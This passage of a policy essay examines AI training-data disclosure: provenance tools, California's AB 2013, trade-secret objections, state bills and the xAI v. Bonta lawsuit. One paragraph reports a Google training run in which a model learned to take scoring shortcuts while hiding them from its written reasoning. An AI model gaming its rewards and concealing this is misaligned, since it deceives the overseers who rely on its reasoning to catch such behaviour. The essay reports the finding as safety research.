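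The tool uses an index because reading through trillions of tokens for every response would take far too long. The index lists every position in the data, sorted by the text that follows it, so the computer can find a phrase the way a reader finds a word in a dictionary. The tool keeps the longest and most unusual matches and retrieves up to ten documents for each. The process took about 4.5 seconds for responses averaging 458 tokens. A user who doubted a claim that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World's Fair could open the web pages where the model might have learned it.

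No summary would make this possible. But a developer could offer such a tool without publishing its data, because only the company running the search needs the full collection. Users would then get some of the benefits of access while the developer stayed in control.

Liu and colleagues warn that a match does not show that a document caused the response. The tool also struggles with reworded text. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports that the tool did much worse than a rival method at finding the source of longer pieces of code with changed names. Other methods estimate which examples influenced an answer, but they need too much computing power to use on trillions of tokens. Eleveld is therefore probably right that causes are easier to trace in a model with a small dataset, though finding matching text requires access to the data rather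 than a narrow model.

### Failures that come from the training method

Jaisimha denies that training data is a trade secret. His colleague Eleveld said on the podcast that the real secrets are in how the data is processed and curated, and that the coalition was not trying to take those. The Transparency Coalition's *Why Training Data Is Not a Trade Secret* points out that food companies must list their ingredients but can keep their "mixing, heating, cooling, and proportioning" secret, and recommends a similar balance for AI.

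This concession makes disclosure easier for companies to accept, but it weakens the argument about safety. Anyone checking a dataset for bias needs to know its proportions. And if curation makes a model safe, outsiders need to know how the developer curated the data.

Some failures have nothing to do with the choice of data. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a mistake Google made during reinforcement learning, in which a model tries solutions and training rewards those that score well. Models often find shortcuts that earn a high score without doing the task properly, so Google penalized the shortcuts. In one run, it accidentally applied the penalty to the reasoning that the model writes before answering.

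Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the details in a passage that Cheng quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026). The run was small and did not contribute to any released model. During training, words associated with cheating became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but signs of cheating in its solutions increased by 26%. The share of its shortcuts that it didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without this pressure on the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before.

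The mistake was in how Google scored the model's work, so a summary of the training data would not have revealed it, and the datasets probably would not have either. To find it, an outsider would have needed to know the scoring method or examine the run.

Other research from Google is more favourable to Jaisimha's case. An interpretability team at Google DeepMind reports in *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties* that most of the properties relevant to Gemini's safety seemed to come from its initial training combined with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example responses. Reinforcement learning appeared to matter less. The team warns that this might not be true of other models or later versions of Gemini. If the finding does apply to them, much of what makes a model safe or unsafe comes from data that AB 2013 covers, though a high-level summary would still reveal little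 about the examples.

Jaisimha's best reply is that accountability must start with disclosure, even if disclosure is not enough. He has never claimed that training data explains every harm. Jernite argued similarly at the 2024 briefing that minimal disclosure would not support full accountability, but that other forms of regulation would need it to be effective. The reply is convincing for questions about where data came from, why a model is biased, or whether its training data included the test questions. It is less convincing for safety as a whole. Testers can find bias or dangerous knowledge in a model without knowing its training data, and preventing mistakes like Google's would require separate rules about methods.

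### Narrow models and the "excellent parrot"

In 2024 Jaisimha hoped that AI would become more specialized. He argued on the podcast that the same model does not need to both summarize Shakespeare and analyze protein chemistry. He praised start-ups from the University of Washington's Institute for Protein Design, which generate synthetic data for their models because they cannot find what they need by crawling the web.

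Developers still build specialized models, but these have not replaced general ones. In October 2026, Google DeepMind's *Gemini* product page listed separate models for video, music, interactive worlds and robotics alongside the general Gemini models. A narrow model is not necessarily safe either. A model trained on a carefully chosen library of virology papers would be narrow but potentially very dangerous. *Deep Ignorance* suggests that developers instead keep the model general and remove the most hazardous material from its training data.

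Jaisimha made his best-known remark about AI's limits in late 2024, on a political podcast from Washington state. Transparency Coalition's *‘We’re starting to see other states act’ on AI* quotes him calling a model "an excellent parrot" with "no notion of the world's deeper underpinnings". The OLMoTrace tool offers a little support for this. When an OLMo model correctly solved a problem from a 2024 mathematics competition, the tool found one of the model's calculations word for word in the training data. But the calculation was a standard one, so the match does not show that the model copied the whole solution.

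The comparison is a poor description of the general models of late 2026, because a system that only repeated its training data could not do some of the work they do. Google's October safety report finds that AI is automating some parts of AI research, although people remain involved and the overall process has not sped up significantly.

Jaisimha added that a model "has no morality", and the coalition's page presents this as a reason why the people who build AI must act responsibly. That conclusion holds however capable the models are, and it arguably matters more as they improve. But as models improve, their behavior becomes harder to predict from a list of their sources, so developers and regulators will need to rely more on testing the models themselves.

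## Trade secrets, cost and what the disclosure laws have produced

Opponents of disclosure laws argue mainly that describing training data would give away secrets and cost too much. Chamber of Progress warned in 2024 that AB 2013 "risks revealing important business information and strategies", according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis. A coalition that included TechNet, another technology trade group, objected to the bill's breadth instead and asked lawmakers to limit it to high-risk systems. TechNet raised the trade-secret objection in Washington state the following year.

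xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has made the most detailed version of the secrecy argument in a lawsuit against AB 2013. US law protects information as a trade secret if it is valuable because others do not know it and its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it that way. In xAI's *Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), the company claims this protection for the sources and sizes of its datasets and for its cleaning methods. It gives the example of a developer that trains a legal model on Justia, a website that publishes case law, as well as on the courts' own sites. Rivals who learned this could collect the same pages. xAI adds that its employees sign confidentiality agreements and can open only the datasets they need.

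### Jaisimha's replies

Jaisimha called the trade-secret objection "a false narrative" when he testified for AB 2013. According to the Transparency Coalition, he argued that generative models "are largely built using the same data" and differ because of the ingenuity that goes into training them, which the bill let developers keep private. He also asked why the industry insisted on "loudly announcing every single licensing deal" if the data was so secret.

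The claim about shared data was truer of early models. Transparency Coalition's *FAQ* supports it by naming Common Crawl (a free archive of web pages), WebText2, Books1 and Wikipedia, all of which OpenAI listed in its 2020 paper on GPT-3. Developers still use much of the same web, but they have added synthetic data, their own users' conversations and archives licensed from publishers. The licensing deals Jaisimha mentions count against his claim, because a company that pays for a newspaper's archive may have material its rivals lack. His claim also weakens Assemblymember Irwin's argument that her bill would help consumers compare competing systems, because the more alike the datasets are, the less anyone can learn from comparing summaries.

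His argument about methods is stronger. OpenAI's GPT-3 paper gave the size of each dataset and its share of the training mix. Wikipedia made up about 0.6% of the collected text but 3% of the mix. WebText2, which consisted of pages that Reddit users had linked to, made up about 4% of the text and 22% of the mix. A rival who knew only the sources and sizes would have badly misjudged the mix. AB 2013 doesn't require developers to disclose the mix, and it allows them to give sizes as ranges.

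xAI's answer is that sources and sizes would be enough to show competitors what they are missing. That is plausible for an unusual source, but not for an entry such as "publicly available web pages". The secrecy objection therefore gets stronger as disclosure becomes more useful. The coalition's own Data Declaration, which gives a name, owner and size for every dataset, would reveal much more than AB 2013 requires.

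Jaisimha returned to the licensing deals at the AB 412 hearing in March 2025, saying "That's not how you treat a trade secret", according to CalMatters' transcript. A company that has announced a deal can hardly claim that its partner's name is secret. But the announcement usually does not reveal how much of the archive the developer used, how it filtered the text or what else it trained on.

Bauer-Kahan, whose bill Jaisimha was there to support, took a different view at the same hearing. She said that developers such as OpenAI "appropriately consider" the full contents of a dataset "a trade secret in a lot of cases". Her bill would have let a developer keep those contents confidential while telling an author whether her book was among them. This answers the secrecy objection better than Jaisimha does, because it works even if the data is a trade secret.

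In its FAQ, the coalition also answers the objection that nobody makes Coca-Cola publish its recipe by pointing out that the company prints the ingredients on every can. The can names water, sweetener and caffeine, but it lists the flavourings that make Coke distinctive only as "natural flavors", a term as vague as "gum base". A similar AI law would let a developer name Common Crawl and list its more unusual sources under a general heading. That would protect genuine secrets, but it would not help an author whose book came from one of those sources.

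### What it costs to keep records

Jaisimha believes that developers already have the information they would need to publish. Richmond's *AI bills aim at transparency, protection of intellectual property* quotes him saying that people who scrape data "have to keep track of what they scraped", and that any competent data engineer would confirm it. The Senate committee's analysis of AB 2013, however, quotes a 2023 finding that many companies keep no record of what their training data contains, "even internally", because they fear finding personal details or copyrighted work in it.

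Both could be right. A scraper's log records which addresses the scraper visited and when, but not who owns the text or whether a page mentions somebody's illness. A company's fear of examining its data is also a reason to require documentation, since a company that doesn't look for problems will not fix them.

Jaisimha's argument is weaker when a developer uses a dataset that someone else compiled. The developer has no scraping log and depends on whatever the dataset's compilers recorded. Researchers in the Data Provenance Initiative audited more than 1,800 text datasets and found that popular hosting sites omitted the licence over 70% of the time.

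Even a court order may not produce a complete list. Law360's *Meta's 'Fanciful' AI Training Disclosures Leave Judge Doubtful* describes a September 2026 hearing where copyright plaintiffs said Meta had disclosed only nine magazine issues from a 17-year period. The judge called the likelihood that Meta had used only nine "rather fanciful". If he is right, Meta either lacks good records or has not searched them properly, and a public summary based on the same search would be just as incomplete.

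Start-ups have less money than large companies to spend on compliance, as EFF argued in opposing AB 412. In *AI Model Facts*, Perault makes the same objection to disclosure laws in general and adds that differing state laws create more work. He wrote it for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI start-ups and has backed xAI. He proposes instead a short fact sheet listing a model's release date, supported languages, benchmark scores and knowledge cutoff date. Only developers of base models would have to publish it, and it would not name any sources of training data.

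He has a point about companies that fine-tune someone else's model, since they may know nothing about the original data. AB 2013 refers to data "used by the developer to train" a system, which suggests that such a company need only describe the data it added, but the act could be clearer. For other companies, the cost depends on how much detail is required. A general summary like those the large developers have posted would be cheap to write, but a start-up would need good records to fill in a Data Declaration for every dataset.

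### Washington and New York

Washington's HB 1168 followed AB 2013 closely but gave enforcement to the attorney general, with fines of $5,000 a day. Jaisimha testified for it on 17 January 2025. According to Transparency Coalition's *Two AI transparency bills get first hearing in Washington legislature* (2025), he told a House committee that companies were already preparing to comply with California's law. This answers the complaint about cost well, because a second state with the same requirements adds little work. Representative Stephanie Barnard preferred to wait and see how the law turned out in California.

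TechNet's lobbyist said the bill could force companies to release trade secrets. Representative Joshua Penner proposed a version that protected trade secrets, but the committee voted it down. Representative Shelley Kloba called his version a "loophole" that would let companies hide any data they deemed secret. She was right to worry, since outsiders could not check whether the withheld information deserved protection.

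The committee approved HB 1168 on 28 January. Jaisimha testified again on 25 February before the House Appropriations Committee, which let the bill die three days later without a vote. Transparency Coalition's *Tech lobby and a tight budget end bid for Washington State AI* (2025) blames lobbying and a state budget shortfall of $10–15 billion. The attorney general's office had estimated that enforcement would cost $1.6 million in the first two years, a tiny part of a two-year budget of about $70 billion. Cost alone probably does not explain the outcome.

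The bill's author, Representative Clyde Shavers, tried again in 2026 with HB 2503. Washington State Legislature's *House Bill 2503* (2026) required developers to comply "without compromising their own intellectual property rights or trade secrets", which conceded much of what Penner had wanted. It also replaced the daily fines with enforcement under the state's consumer protection act. Even so, The Nexus of Privacy's *2026 Washington state legislature* (2026) lists it among the AI bills that did not pass. FastDemocracy's *HB 2503* (2026) shows no action after the bill went to the Appropriations Committee on 30 January, and Rendorio (2026) reported that bills had to pass their first chamber by 17 February.

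New York has come closer to passing a law. According to PRIA's *Establishes the artificial intelligence training data transparency act*, the state Assembly passed A6578, by Assembly Member Alex Bores, in June 2025, but the Senate did not act on it. The Assembly passed an amended version in May 2026, and FastDemocracy's *A 6578* shows that the Senate passed it on 4 June. The bill then needed Governor Kathy Hochul's approval, but the law firm Clark Hill predicted in *New York Ends Legislative Session Focused on Surveillance Pricing and Website Crawlers* (2026) that she was unlikely to act on any of the session's bills before the November election. The last action in FastDemocracy's record is the bill's return to the Assembly in June.

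### *xAI v. Bonta*

xAI sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, on 29 December 2025, three days before AB 2013 took effect. It called the act a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). The next day it posted a limited summary of its data. It then asked for a preliminary injunction, an order that would have stopped California from enforcing the act against it while the case continued.

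One of xAI's claims rests on the Fifth Amendment, which bars the government from taking private property for public use without paying for it. The company argues that a trade secret is property whose value depends on excluding others from it, so forcing the owner to publish it amounts to taking it. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), a case about pesticide data, the Supreme Court accepted that the amendment can protect trade secrets. But it rejected Monsanto's claim over data that Monsanto had submitted knowing the law allowed disclosure. By that reasoning, xAI may have a stronger claim over models it released before AB 2013 passed than over later ones.

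Judge Jesus Bernal refused the injunction on 4 March 2026. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026) reports that he accepted datasets could be trade secrets, but found that xAI had not identified any trade secrets of its own. xAI conceded in its complaint that many companies' datasets overlap, and did not allege that its own were unique or unusually large, or that its cleaning methods were distinctive. The ruling therefore does not support Jaisimha's broader claim that training data is not a trade secret. xAI could still win the trade-secret argument with better evidence.

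xAI's free-speech claim is more threatening to other disclosure laws. The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak as well as to silence them, and courts test such laws with varying strictness. xAI wants strict scrutiny, under which California would have to prove that the act serves a compelling interest and is tightly fitted to it. Courts usually apply intermediate scrutiny to commercial speech, requiring a substantial interest and a law that goes no further than necessary. California and its supporters want an even more lenient test for factual information about products.

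Bernal chose intermediate scrutiny because the summaries tell people about a product they might use. He did not believe xAI's claim that no consumer could learn anything useful from them, but he said there was not yet enough evidence to decide whether the act requires more than necessary. He concluded that xAI had shown "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits", but that this was not enough for an injunction (quoted in MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law*, 2026). He also rejected a claim that the act was too vague, noting that xAI used the word "dataset" freely in its own complaint.

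This defence of AB 2013 relies on the law's value to consumers, while Jaisimha's case is largely about authors, people whose personal details developers have collected, and auditors looking for bias. A law written mainly for those groups would be harder to defend as a regulation of commercial speech. His claim that developers use largely the same data does not help California either, since it implies that consumers would gain little from comparing summaries.

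xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Whitmer and Rashkovich (2026), in *What Data Was Your AI Trained On?*, warn that a win for xAI on free speech would give companies "a roadmap for challenging every state AI transparency law". They work for a legal nonprofit that filed a brief supporting California. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that a ruling based on trade secrets or vagueness would probably do less damage to other laws.

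The judges heard the appeal on 18 November 2026, and one of them asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. The court had not published a decision by 28 November, according to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026). AB 2013 remains in force during the appeal. The appeal concerns only the injunction, so the underlying claims would remain undecided even if California wins.

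### What developers have posted

OpenAI's summary covers its systems together. Popular AI reports that it lists public material, data from partners, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data, and that OpenAI began collecting data around 2018. xAI's summary also uses broad categories, including public internet data and third-party material. CAIDP, a policy group that supports the law, presents OpenAI's and Anthropic's postings as signs that leading companies are working to comply in *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026). The postings suggest that companies can afford to publish a general summary. But an illustrator could not tell from them whether any of these companies had used her drawings, and a buyer would have little basis for choosing between the companies.

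xAI insists that its posting reveals no trade secrets, but fears that California will demand more. California replies that the act requires only high-level descriptions. If a posting like xAI's is enough, the secrecy objection largely disappears, along with most of the benefits Jaisimha expects. If it is not, the summaries could become more useful, but the court would have to take xAI's claim to trade secrets more seriously.

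The European Union asks for more detail. Its AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, and the European Commission issued a template for it in July 2025. Large developers must name the main public datasets they used and list the top 10% of the web domains they scraped, by amount of content. A newspaper could check the list for its site, but an author whose book someone had posted on another site would still struggle to find the book.

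Voluntary disclosure has fallen short. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, a Stanford-led project, scores major developers out of 100 on what they disclose about their models. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, and training data was among the subjects companies were most secretive about. Part of the fall may reflect new questions and the addition of companies such as xAI, which scored 14. IBM scored 95, so a company can disclose a great deal and stay in business. The 2025 scores were published before AB 2013 took effect, so they cannot show whether the act has helped.

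In *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, Shen and colleagues identify three reasons why disclosure laws disappoint. One is a specification gap, a mismatch between a law's goals and the information it requires. AB 2013 has this gap because it is supposed to help with copyright but does not require developers to list the titles of any works. Another is an enforcement gap, which arises when nobody makes sure that companies comply. Popular AI notes that California could use its Unfair Competition Law against a developer that posts an inadequate summary, and that the state's justice department has requested money to monitor compliance. According to the coalition's FAQ, consumers and competitors were expected to help by challenging false descriptions, but a vague summary can be true and so give them nothing false to challenge.

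The third problem is an impact gap, in which companies publish the information but neither their behaviour nor public understanding changes. Jaisimha expects developers to choose better data once they have to disclose it, and research on food labels gives this some support. A 2019 meta-analysis of 60 studies found that labelling cut people's energy intake by about 7%. Manufacturers sometimes changed much more, reducing the artificial trans fat in their products by about 64%. But trans fat was a single, measurable ingredient with a well-known harm, and a laboratory could check the label by testing the food, whereas nobody can check a training-data summary that way.
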